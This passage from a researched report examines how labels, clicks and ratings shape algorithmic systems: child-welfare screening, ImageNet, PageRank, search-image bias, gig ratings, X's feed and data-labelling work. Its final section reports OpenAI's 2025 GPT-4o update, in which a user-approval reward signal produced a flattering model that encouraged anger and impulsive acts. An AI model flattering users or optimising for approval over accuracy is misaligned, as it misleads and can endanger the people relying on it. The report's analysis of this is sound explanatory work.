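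A tool built on such records might make matters worse. NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* describes research from Carnegie Mellon University in which the Allegheny tool flagged for investigation nearly a third of cases involving Black children and less than 21% of those involving white children. Social workers' decisions reduced the difference.

Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared the county's decisions before and after it introduced the tool. The racial gap in investigations narrowed by about 3 percentage points, and the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. These findings are compatible with the Carnegie Mellon result, because a tool can make unequal recommendations and still lead staff to treat similar families more equally than they did without it. Most of the change came from high-risk reports, for which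 the software recommended an investigation regardless of the child's race.

Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) attributes the smaller racial disparity to the county opening cases for more white children, so a narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean that officials intervened in fewer Black families. The increase could be an improvement, since Baron and colleagues suggest that officials leave some white children in dangerous homes.

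The tool's effect is also hard to separate from that of other reforms. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) credits the improvement to the tool together with "surrounding policy and practice changes". For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to rule out such changes by using abuse reports as a comparison group, since state law requires staff to investigate these whatever the score. They could not do this for the decision to investigate. One of the three researchers works at Auckland University of Technology. The county had selected a team from that university for the project, according to Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019).

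Rittenhouse and colleagues also found fewer errors for both Black and white children after the tool came into use. But they judged errors by whether a child was later removed from home, and Baron and colleagues' results from Michigan give reason to doubt that removals are an unbiased standard. Problems with labels can therefore affect how a system is evaluated as well as how it is trained.

### Categories that no picture could justify

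In all of these cases, the system's builders chose a label related to what they wanted to know. Some labels in the ImageNet picture collection could not have been right for any photograph.

ImageNet's makers took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and paid crowd workers to check which pictures fit each category. WordNet includes nouns for people, so ImageNet ended up with more than 2,800 categories of people, including "kleptomaniac" and "loser". A photograph can't show that somebody steals compulsively, so workers who accepted pictures for categories like these had little to go on except a stranger's appearance, and the request implied that appearance was enough.

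In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen drew attention to these categories with an essay and a website that applied them to visitors' own photographs. The same year, ImageNet's makers judged more than half of the person categories unsafe, mostly because they were offensive or sensitive, and announced that they would remove them along with about 600,000 pictures. This could not affect copies people had already downloaded or models already trained on them. But most researchers trained their models on a smaller version of ImageNet with 1,000 categories, hardly any of which were of people.

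Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing the People Back In*, took Crawford and Paglen's work as a model for studying the history of datasets. They argue that once a dataset is established, researchers tend to treat it as neutral and forget the many subjective decisions that went into it. They also argue that collecting more data from underrepresented groups is not a sufficient remedy. In ImageNet's case, a more diverse set of pictures labelled "loser" would have spread the insult more evenly across groups without removing it.

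### How common such failures are

These cases are a poor sample because of how they came to light. Collier walked past an open door, and five people talked to a reporter about Amazon. Obermeyer and colleagues had a live system's inputs, predictions and objective, along with patients' later health. They describe this as a rare opportunity because companies usually keep such algorithms private. The people being classified may not know that there is anything to report. Dastin notes that job applicants might never learn that an employer had used software to assess them.

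Collecting more cases would not show how often classifiers fail. The AI Incident Database relies on reports that people submit, so it doesn't count the classifiers that work acceptably or the failures that nobody noticed or thought worth reporting. It also lists the 1988 editorial about St George's under 1998, so its dates need checking.

The hospital study comes closest to showing that a problem was widespread. Obermeyer and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how well they predicted cost. Using spending as the label was evidently normal in the industry, though the racial gap may have been larger or smaller in the other nine. To estimate how often classifiers fail in this way, auditors would need access to a random sample of the systems in use, including those that nobody has complained about, and a measure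 of the outcome that does not come from the same records.

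## Field studies of ranking systems built on links, clicks and ratings

The classifiers in these cases learned mainly from what institutions had decided or recorded. Ranking systems often learn more directly from the public, through links, clicks and ratings. Outside researchers can rarely inspect these systems, but they can record what the systems show people and sometimes compare the results before and after a change.

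### Links as unequal votes

*The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) presented the prototype of Google. Search engines at the time relied heavily on matching words, and a major one had answered the query "Bill Clinton" with a page that contained only a picture and the words "Bill Clinton Sucks". Brin and Page wanted to put important pages first, and they used links as evidence of importance because people who link to a page usually think it is worth reading.

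They called their measure PageRank. If pages T1 to Tn link to page A, its rank is

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T1) / C(T1) + … + PR(Tn) / C(Tn)).

C(T1) is the number of links on page T1, and d is a number between 0 and 1, usually 0.85. With d at 0.85, every page gets 0.15 whether or not anyone links to it, and passes on 85% of its rank, divided equally among the pages it links to. Because each rank depends on the others, the program starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the ranks settle.

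Suppose the web consists of three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A.

| Page | Links to the page | PageRank |
|---|---|---|
| A | One, from C | 1.16 |
| B | One, from A | 0.64 |
| C | Two, from A and B | 1.19 |

A and B each have one incoming link, but A's rank is 1.8 times B's. C has a high rank and links only to A, so its link adds 1.01 to A's rank. A divides the rank it passes on between two pages, so its link adds only 0.49 to B's rank.

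Brin and Page explain the formula by imagining a "random surfer" who keeps clicking on links but sometimes gets bored and jumps to a random page. With d at 0.85, the surfer has a 15% chance of jumping at each step. Dividing the ranks in the example by three gives the share of time the surfer would spend on each page, which is 39% for A, 21% for B and 40% for C.

Brin and Page's formula treats a link as a vote, which counts for more if many other people have linked to the page it comes from. They considered a page generally worth looking at even if its only link came from somewhere like Yahoo's home page. People without a website could not vote. The formula also doesn't account for the reason for a link, so linking to a page to warn readers about it raises its rank as much as linking to recommend it.

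The designers also influence the order. Brin and Page suggested that the bored surfer could always restart from a chosen page or group of pages, which would allow personalized results and make the ranking harder to manipulate. If the surfer in the example always restarted from A, A's rank would rise to 1.36 and C's would fall to 1.07, putting A first without any change to the links. Brin and Page called PageRank "an objective measure" of a page's importance, and it is objective in the sense that the program applies the rule they wrote to every link in the same way.

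### Searching for a "person"

Outsiders can compare Google's results with facts about the places where people search, even though they can't recompute its rankings today. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) did this with image search in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*. They searched for "person" in each country's main language, using a connection that appeared to be in that country, and calculated the ratio of men to women in the first 100 results. The word for "person" usually has a single form, unlike the word for "doctor", which has separate male and female forms in many languages.

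The researchers then compared the results with an index of inequality between men and women in work, education, health and politics. Across 37 countries, more unequal countries had a higher share of men in the pictures, with a correlation of 0.47. When the researchers repeated the searches three months later in 52 countries, the correlation was 0.50. Men made up about 90% of the people pictured in the results for Hungary and Turkey, half for Iceland and Finland, and 30% for Belgium.

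A correlation of 0.50 means inequality accounts for a quarter of the variation between countries. Some of the rest is probably noise, since the two rounds of results for the same countries had a correlation of 0.60. The comparison also can't show why inequality and the results are related. Websites in unequal countries may publish fewer pictures of women, users there may click on them less often, or some other difference between the countries may explain both the inequality and the pictures.

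To see how such results affect viewers, Vlasceanu and Amodio showed 130 Americans what looked like image search results for four obscure jobs: chandler (candles), draper (cloth), peruker (wigs) and lapidary (gems). Some sets of pictures were 90% men, like the Hungarian results, and others were half men, like the Icelandic ones. Beforehand, participants tended to think a man was more likely to do each job. Afterwards, they named a woman as more likely 58% of the time if they had seen a balanced set and 31% of the time if they had seen a mostly male one. They then chose between a male and a female applicant, and picked the woman about 24 percentage points more often after a balanced set than after a mostly male one. In a second experiment, sets that were 70% women made participants think of the jobs as female.

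Few people know what a peruker looks like, and the participants answered just after seeing the pictures. Image results probably influence people less when the job is familiar. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites a 2015 study in which image results shifted people's perceptions of how many men and women work in an occupation by about 7%. The hiring choices in the experiment also had no effect on Google, so Vlasceanu and Amodio tested two parts of a feedback loop but did not show a complete one.

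In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 kinds of people, from "neighbour" to "physicist", and paid 6,392 crowd workers to say whether the faces were male or female. For the 685 occupations they could match with official American figures, men made up 54% of the workforce in the average occupation and 57.5% of the faces. Word embeddings trained on Google News showed no overall lean towards men for the same occupations. One reason for the difference between images and text may be that a writer can mention a doctor without giving a gender, which is hard to do in a photograph.

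The researchers also had 423 Americans use Google to find either pictures or news descriptions of 22 occupations, and then rate each occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The picture group's ratings were on average 0.06 further from zero than the text group's. The average rating for "model" was −0.62 in the picture group and −0.32 in the text group. The text group's ratings were about as far from zero as those of a comparison group that had searched for things like apples and guitars.

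The pictures came most often from personal blogs, followed by business, news and stock-photo websites. Guilbeault and colleagues think the bias comes partly from what bloggers choose to display and partly from which news and pictures audiences prefer. Neither the bloggers nor the audiences were trying to show a search engine what a banker looks like. Google's ranking could increase or reduce the bias, but measuring its effect would require comparing the pictures it showed with all the pictures it could have shown.

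Online pictures also misrepresent age. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women looked younger than men across occupations and social roles, although the American census shows no systematic age difference between men and women at work. Nature Asia reports that the researchers then had ChatGPT write about 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, using male and female names. ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger on average, and when asked to assess the résumés, it rated older men above women. The same stereotype appears in a system trained largely on text, though the résumés don't show whether ChatGPT learned it from web pages or at a later stage of training.

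### Customers' ratings and workers' pay

Ratings are more deliberate than links or clicks, but the people who give them may still not know how they are used. Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun and two colleagues studied a platform that people in the United States and Canada use to hire workers for jobs in their homes. They published the results in *Nature* in 2025 and summarized them in *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*. Customers rated each worker from one to five stars, and the platform used these ratings to calculate pay.

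Rice Business' *Thumbs Up* describes data covering 100,759 jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings. White workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-White workers 4.72. The rating gap was small, but non-White workers earned 91 cents for every dollar that White workers earned. At that rate, a non-White worker would earn about $3,600 less than a White worker who earned $40,000 a year.

Very few customers need to be biased to produce such a difference. If 3.5% of customers gave a non-White worker three stars where they would have given a White worker five, the average would fall by 0.07. About 85% of ratings were five stars, so four stars counted as low, even if the customer meant it as praise. Workers' pay thus depended on a convention that some customers probably didn't know.

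The ratings alone can't rule out a difference in the quality of the work. An unannounced change to the platform helped the researchers test that explanation. The platform replaced the stars with a choice between thumbs up and thumbs down, and the researchers compared the racial gap before and after. This is called a natural experiment, because something outside the researchers' control changes people's circumstances much as an experimenter would. Customers and workers could not prepare for the change or choose which system to use. A general rise or fall in the quality of work at the same time would not have distorted the comparison unless it affected White and non-White workers differently.

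After the switch from star ratings to thumbs ratings, the researchers no longer found a racial gap in ratings or income. White workers received a thumbs up 95.9% of the time and non-White workers 95.4%. Rice Business says the improvement applied to new workers, who had no earlier star ratings.

In the researchers' online experiments, participants rated identical work by White and non-White workers. Those who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality gave non-White workers lower ratings on the five-star scale, but their views affected their ratings less when they used thumbs up or down. This makes it less likely that the star ratings had recorded a real difference in quality that the thumbs ratings missed.

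Thumbs ratings could reduce racial bias in two ways. They might discard the difference between four stars and five, because a slightly biased customer gives a thumbs up in either case, or they might make customers think about whether the job was done well. To test the second explanation, the researchers kept the five stars but told some participants to consider only whether the performance was good or bad. These participants rated non-White workers more favourably than participants with the same racial attitudes who had no such instruction. A platform could therefore reduce the bias by changing the question it asks customers as well as its rating scale.

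Most of the detail that the stars added on this platform was of little use. Botelho and colleagues suggest that a company that needs more detail could ask several yes-or-no questions about specific parts of the job. Two-point scales are not always better, though, since Ali and colleagues found that a finer scale worked better for training language models to be less toxic.

The study covered only male workers on one home-services platform. The customers were the source of the bias, but the company decided how much a small difference in their ratings would hurt a worker. Customers' bias also extends beyond gig work. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes a study of an American restaurant chain that found evidence of race and gender discrimination in customers' feedback. Ravanera notes in *Changing the five star rating scale can eliminate effects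 of racism* that nobody yet knows whether switching to thumbs would help in offline workplaces.

### Three ways to order the same feed

A social-media company can order posts by time, by what it expects people to react to, or by what people say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared all three on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose afterwards which results to treat as tests.

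In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the site's algorithm had picked for them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including what emotions it expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

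Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, reposting or staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the tweets it selected differed from the latest tweets.

| What participants reported | Difference from time order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
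| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Readers reported feeling more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety, all the emotions the survey covered, from the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose than from tweets in time order. The researchers had expected the algorithm's tweets to make readers happier and less angry, since Twitter wanted readers to come back. Readers slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those they would have seen in time order.

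Milli and colleagues then built the third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's feed.

Most of the political improvement came from removing tweets participants disagreed with. The new feed had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much hostility towards the other side as before. A feed that follows what people say they want may therefore be more agreeable but also more one-sided. An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found nearly the opposite for race and religion. Ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group than ranking by stated preference did. Perhaps people see favouring their own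 race as an impulse to resist, but favouring their own party as a considered choice.

The result may also depend on the small supply of tweets. The researchers had about 20 for each person, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in score by putting tweets without hostility towards the other side first, instead of choosing at random, people saw much less hostility but no more tweets from their own side. The researchers' own judgment about hostility decided the order only where participants had expressed no preference.

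The participants were younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall, and they judged each tweet individually, which people don't normally do when scrolling. The researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets' content and reached similar conclusions using its labels.

### How an angry reply comes to count as interest

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why X's feed departs from what its users care about. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X gave the researchers access to their feeds and completed a survey based on a standard list of 19 values, such as caring for others, tradition and personal security. A language model trained on people's judgments then labelled the values each post expressed.

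The researchers looked at posts from accounts that each user followed and calculated which values made a post more likely to reach the user's "For You" feed, which X's algorithm fills. The algorithm was more likely to show posts about following rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition, and less likely to show posts about caring for people, being dependable and protecting nature.

A rank correlation measures how closely these patterns matched users' own priorities. It is 1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The values in posts from followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.30 with the user's own, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The values that the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 (−0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans). In a second study, the correlation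 was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The finding that X's algorithm promotes values contrary to users' own is therefore fairly secure for Democrats but doubtful for Republicans.

Users' own reactions suggest a reason.

| Reaction | Match with Democrats' values | Match with Republicans' values |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

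People tended to like and repost what matched their values, but their replies had little relation to those values. Although only 6.8% of reactions were replies, Twitter's algorithm gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, according to documentation the company published in 2023. At that weight, the 68 replies in every 1,000 reactions would count for about twice as much as the other 932 if those were all likes.

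This kind of algorithm estimates how likely the user is to react to a post in each possible way, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds the results. The next table uses invented probabilities to show how the weight on replies can affect the total.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts as 1 like | Score if a reply counts as 27 likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
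| One the user agrees with | 10% | 0.5% | 0.105 | 0.235 |
| One that angers the user | 2% | 1% | 0.030 | 0.290 |

With equal weights, the agreeable post ranks well above the annoying one. With the heavier weight on replies, the annoying post ranks first, even though the user is ten times as likely to like an agreeable post as to reply to an annoying one. Suppose the user then replies "This is disgraceful" to the annoying post. If the system records only that the user replied, it will learn to predict more replies to similar posts and rank them higher, so the user will see more of them and have more chances to object.

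Motives other than anger get lost in the same way. Young people interviewed for *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* described reacting to posts out of concern or to support someone, and then seeing more of the same material. Michael Bernstein, who worked on the study of X, says in Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* that platforms misread all such reactions as "a kind of desire for more".

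The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the mismatch. The analysis of users' own behavior used 961 reactions from 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, there were only about 65. The researchers did not test whether changing people's replies would change their feeds, and they say that a larger, causal test is still needed. Reactions from the whole platform could also explain part of the difference between the parties, because popular posts on X fitted Republicans' values better. A Democrat who never replied might therefore still see posts that clashed with their values.

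Some support came from the company's side. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds, and that X knew angry replies were bringing people more of it. Bier added that X had recently made predicted replies count 15 times as much when a friend wrote the post, and that this had cut ragebait to about a tenth of its previous level. X has not published data that outsiders could use to check that figure. If the figure is right, changing one setting greatly altered what people saw without any change in what they wanted or how they behaved.

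### Whether behaviour shows what people want

Companies that rank by engagement can argue that people's behaviour is better evidence of what they want than their answers to a survey. Someone may tell a researcher that they value kindness, then spend the evening arguing with strangers and perhaps enjoy it. Economists call the wishes inferred from such choices revealed preferences. Twitter's own experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed than with posts in time order. Surveys can also mislead because people like to give answers that make them look good.

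This is a reasonable objection to ranking by surveys alone, but it doesn't justify the ranking that X used. Likes, reposts and replies are all behaviour, and in the study of X they implied different rankings. Somebody had to decide that a reply should count for more than a like. If X had given most weight to reposts, it could equally have claimed to follow users' behaviour, and the feed might have been much closer to their stated values.

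Users can reveal a preference only among the things they are offered, just as the labellers who never saw a religious answer from a chatbot could not choose one. *The Missing Link* (2026) points out that users cannot click for qualities they can't see, such as whether somebody has checked the facts in a post. A reader who wants reliable news but gets ten dubious stories may open the most interesting one, and the system will record an interest in dubious stories.

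Time spent on a site is ambiguous as well, because people may stay for an hour and wish they hadn't. Milli and colleagues describe newer methods that give more weight to whether a user comes back later, on the theory that people return to what they found worthwhile. These methods may filter out some impulsive reactions, but people also return to habits they would like to break.

People's stated preferences are also an incomplete guide. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built around users' values could become "value echo chambers", where people see only posts that share their outlook. The researchers have built a browser extension that reorders a feed by the user's stated values, but they don't regard it as a cure. They also mention promoting posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide, an idea X already uses to select the fact-checks it calls Community Notes.

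### Separating the algorithm from its users' choices

A feed may be full of angry posts because the algorithm favors them or because the user chose to follow angry people. Later studies of YouTube found that many viewers reached extreme videos through subscriptions or links on other sites, although critics had long suspected the platform of leading viewers to them step by step. To separate these causes, Milli et al. and Epstein et al. compared the algorithm's choices with posts from accounts that the same person followed.

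The comparison works only if people's choice of accounts is their own. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that this is only partly true. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks. The main results come from 4,965 people who answered a survey at the end.

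About a quarter of them had been using the feed in time order before the experiment. The next table shows how those who switched to the algorithm differed afterwards from those who did not.

| Outcome | Stayed with time order | Switched to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chosen policy priorities that Republicans emphasized | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
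| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Among people who had already been using the algorithm, switching it off made no significant difference to any of these. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. It showed them posts by conservative activists, and some of them began following those activists and kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. The algorithm had therefore also changed the chronological feed, which researchers use to represent users' own choices.

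This finding affects how to read the other two studies. If the algorithm has already influenced whom people follow, comparing its feed with posts from those accounts will leave out part of its effect. This earlier influence may also explain why researchers found no effect on political attitudes when they switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram in an earlier experiment during the 2020 American election, since some of the effect could have occurred before the experiment began.

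The experiment also has limits. People who had avoided X's default feed are unusual, so the algorithm might affect others differently. Not everyone kept to the assigned feed, which probably makes the effects look smaller than they were. The algorithm had no significant effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one. It changed views on particular policies and current events, which may be easier to shift.

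Following an account may also matter less than it used to. *The Missing Link* reports that only 7% of what people see on Instagram, and 17% on Facebook, comes from friends or accounts they follow. An algorithm selects the rest by inferring their interests, so researchers have fewer deliberate choices by users to compare its selections with.

None of these studies could measure how the algorithm affects the people who write posts. If angry posts reach more readers, some writers will learn to be angrier, and their posts will then appear in all their followers' feeds, including chronological ones. Researchers can't detect this by assigning individual users to different feeds, because those users all read posts from the same writers. They would need to change the ranking for whole communities whose members mostly read each other, and only the company that runs the platform can easily do that.

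## Interviews, leaked documents and company reports on who controls the labels

Researchers who can't experiment on a company's system can still interview the people who label its data and read the instructions they're given. These interviews and instructions are the most direct evidence of how much labels depend on the labellers' own views and how much on rules set by others.

### Categories handed down by clients

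*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two companies that label pictures and video for clients. The company in Buenos Aires employed about 200 data workers, mostly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, at Argentina's minimum wage of $1.70 an hour. The much smaller company in Sofia gave work to about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East. The researchers interviewed 24 people, including labellers and managers at both companies, managers of larger labelling companies in Iraq, Kenya and India, and staff at a Berlin company that uses labelled pictures.

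Workers in Sofia labelled images for a project on face recognition for mobile phones. In emailed instructions, the client told them to draw a box around each face and record the person's sex (male or female), age band and ethnicity, choosing from Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. When the researchers asked how anyone could tell whether a woman was over 65, Ali, a labeller who also managed the project, zoomed in on the skin around her eyes and said, "Everything is clear!" He said nobody had asked him a question about the project.

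The list of ethnicities had no obvious place for people from the Middle East, like the workers themselves. Workers could freely choose five keywords for each picture, but the instructions did not let them add an ethnicity or record that a face did not reveal one. If they had been unsure, the company would have asked the client. "We usually obey everything that they say," its founder explained. In Buenos Aires, labellers' questions went to a reviewer, then to a team leader, a quality analyst and finally the client. Managers at all the labelling companies defined quality in much the same way, as doing what the client expects.

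Another project in Buenos Aires gave labellers unusual freedom. A large company wanted to count the vehicles in footage from a petrol station and let the labellers devise the categories. The team began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. Several of them worried that they didn't know what the client wanted. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," the quality analyst said. A model trained on these labels would have reflected the workers' guesses about what the client wanted.

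Miceli and colleagues conclude that clients impose their own meanings on data, and that workers rarely notice because the categories seem self-evident. These projects support the first claim well, but the second is harder to establish, because workers who find a client's categories obvious may simply agree with them. Workers also didn't always want more discretion. Several said that clear instructions and fewer categories made the work easier, and some struggled to meet short deadlines. The researchers chose companies with traditional management because they expected the hierarchy to be easier to trace there, so clients' control may work differently on crowdsourcing sites.

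### What instructions leave to the labeller

*Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends this argument to the whole industry. It argues that the values of the companies that order labels enter the data through the task instructions, so a small number of people at technology companies and leading institutions decide which labels are correct. Many labellers live in poorer countries and apply social categories from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They influence the system but have no authority over it, and they seldom have a way to challenge these categories.

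The paper is mainly theoretical and draws on fieldwork by Miceli and colleagues, so it doesn't independently confirm their findings. Six of its seven authors were affiliated with Google, which gives them some knowledge of the industry from the buyers' side.

The argument is right about who sets the rules, but labellers have more discretion under those rules than it implies. In the experiments described earlier, people who rated the same posts under the same instructions gave different answers depending on their politics and their attitudes to race. A labeller told to choose one of seven ethnicities can't change the list but still has to judge each face, while a labeller asked whether a comment is offensive has to decide nearly everything. So whoever writes the instructions also decides how much the labellers' views will matter.

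Working conditions can also limit labellers' judgment. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15 of them, conducted between April and July 2025. AWU-CWA is the Alphabet Workers Union, named after Google's parent company, and TechEquity is a campaign group. The workers' median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Of those who answered, 87% said they were regularly given tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Some tasks came with an estimated completion time, and more than half of the workers given these estimates felt they were often too short for accurate work. A label given in a hurry may not reflect the worker's considered opinion or a careful reading of the rule.

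Kirn Gill, who rates Google's search results for the contractor Telus, told the researchers that Google runs the same search through two versions of its algorithm and shows raters both sets of results side by side. Raters judge which set better meets the user's needs, but this gives them no say in what the two versions were designed to do. Other workers rated AI tools' answers and were frustrated that they could not give nuanced feedback.

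The union and TechEquity recruited people through social media and workers' networks, and both campaign on such issues. Dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages may not hold for data workers in general. This matters less for the descriptions of how the tasks work, which workers had little reason to distort.

WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes 137 interviews that Ter Hoeven and her team conducted with data workers in Europe. On some platforms, an algorithm determines whether a worker gets a task and sometimes how much the task pays. People who can lose work this way have a reason to give whatever answer they think is expected.

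### From filtering abuse to rating conversations

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) gave an early account of the labelling behind ChatGPT. Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to the outsourcing company Sama for labelling. Some described murder, torture or the sexual abuse of children in graphic detail. According to MobileSyrup, the labellers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, and OpenAI confirmed that Sama's employees in Kenya had contributed to its tool for detecting toxic content. PC Gamer's *To make an AI chat bot behave* explains that the labelled passages trained a second AI to recognize similar text and remove it from ChatGPT's answers.

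People with very different outlooks would probably classify most of this material the same way, so the workers' values may have made little difference to the filter. OpenAI's decision about what to filter out probably mattered more.

By 2026, contractors were also judging ChatGPT's manners in everyday conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked instructions, internal messages and an interview to describe a project in which hundreds of contractors read real users' chats, summarize what each user seems to want, and rate and criticize possible answers. The contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of a user's past use of ChatGPT, which can include where the user may live. OpenAI uses software to remove personal information before contractors see the chats, and acknowledges that the software makes mistakes.

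The guidelines deal largely with style. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which summarizes Cox's reporting, says that reviewers check for flattery, condescension, emojis and "AI-speak". ChatGPT must not pretend to be human, so it may say "I found some information" but not "I know what that's like".

That last rule leaves reviewers little discretion, since they are supposed to mark the phrase down even if they find it comforting. Other guidelines leave them much more. Under one guide, the style should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm", so the reviewer has to decide how much warmth is appropriate in a reply about, say, a divorce. One reviewer complained that the rules kept changing and often contradicted each other. When two rules conflict, the reviewer has to choose between them, though presumably nobody intended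 that.

OpenAI's contractors may not use AI to make their judgments. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several lost their jobs for doing so. One contractor who admitted using AI said, "I just needed a little boost." Other contractors check the work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, too many dashes or suspiciously fast completion. Under their instructions, they must not explain their suspicions, since this would help people avoid detection. The checkers may not use AI either, even to correct their grammar.

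These rules matter because, in Taori and Hashimoto's model of repeated retraining, labels from people limit how far a bias can grow. If people supply half of the new labels, the limit is twice what one round of training can add. If, without the developer knowing, a fifth of those labels come from an AI with the same biases, people supply only 40% of the new labels, and the limit rises to two and a half times what one round can add.

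Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst, but doubted that this had much effect because hundreds of other people were rating too. The arithmetic supports this doubt. If 99 raters in 100 pick the better of two answers 80% of the time and the other always picks the worse one, the better answer's share of the choices falls only from 80% to 79.2%. A conscientious labeller who quietly ignores a guideline they think is wrong would similarly have little effect.

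Users may not know that people can read their chats. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI did not answer when asked where it tells users this, and pointed to a help page only after the story had appeared. Anthropic also uses human reviewers, but only for the chats of users who have turned on a setting that allows it.

### How users' approval helped to produce a flattering chatbot

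Users' ratings can have a large effect when a company adds them together. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explains what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

During training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several weighted reward signals, which measure such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened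 its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI has not disclosed the weights, but a hypothetical example shows how an extra signal can change the result. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on expected thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer ranks higher on the main signal alone, but the flattering one ranks higher if the thumbs signal has more than half the weight of the main one, even though nobody's opinion of either answer has changed.

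OpenAI did not catch the problem in testing. The new model mostly did well on standard tests of behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. The company also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the existing one. The users seemed to like the new model, but the comparison relied partly on thumbs up and down, so it was likely to miss the same problem as the reward signal. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the users' positive reactions, which it later called "the wrong call".

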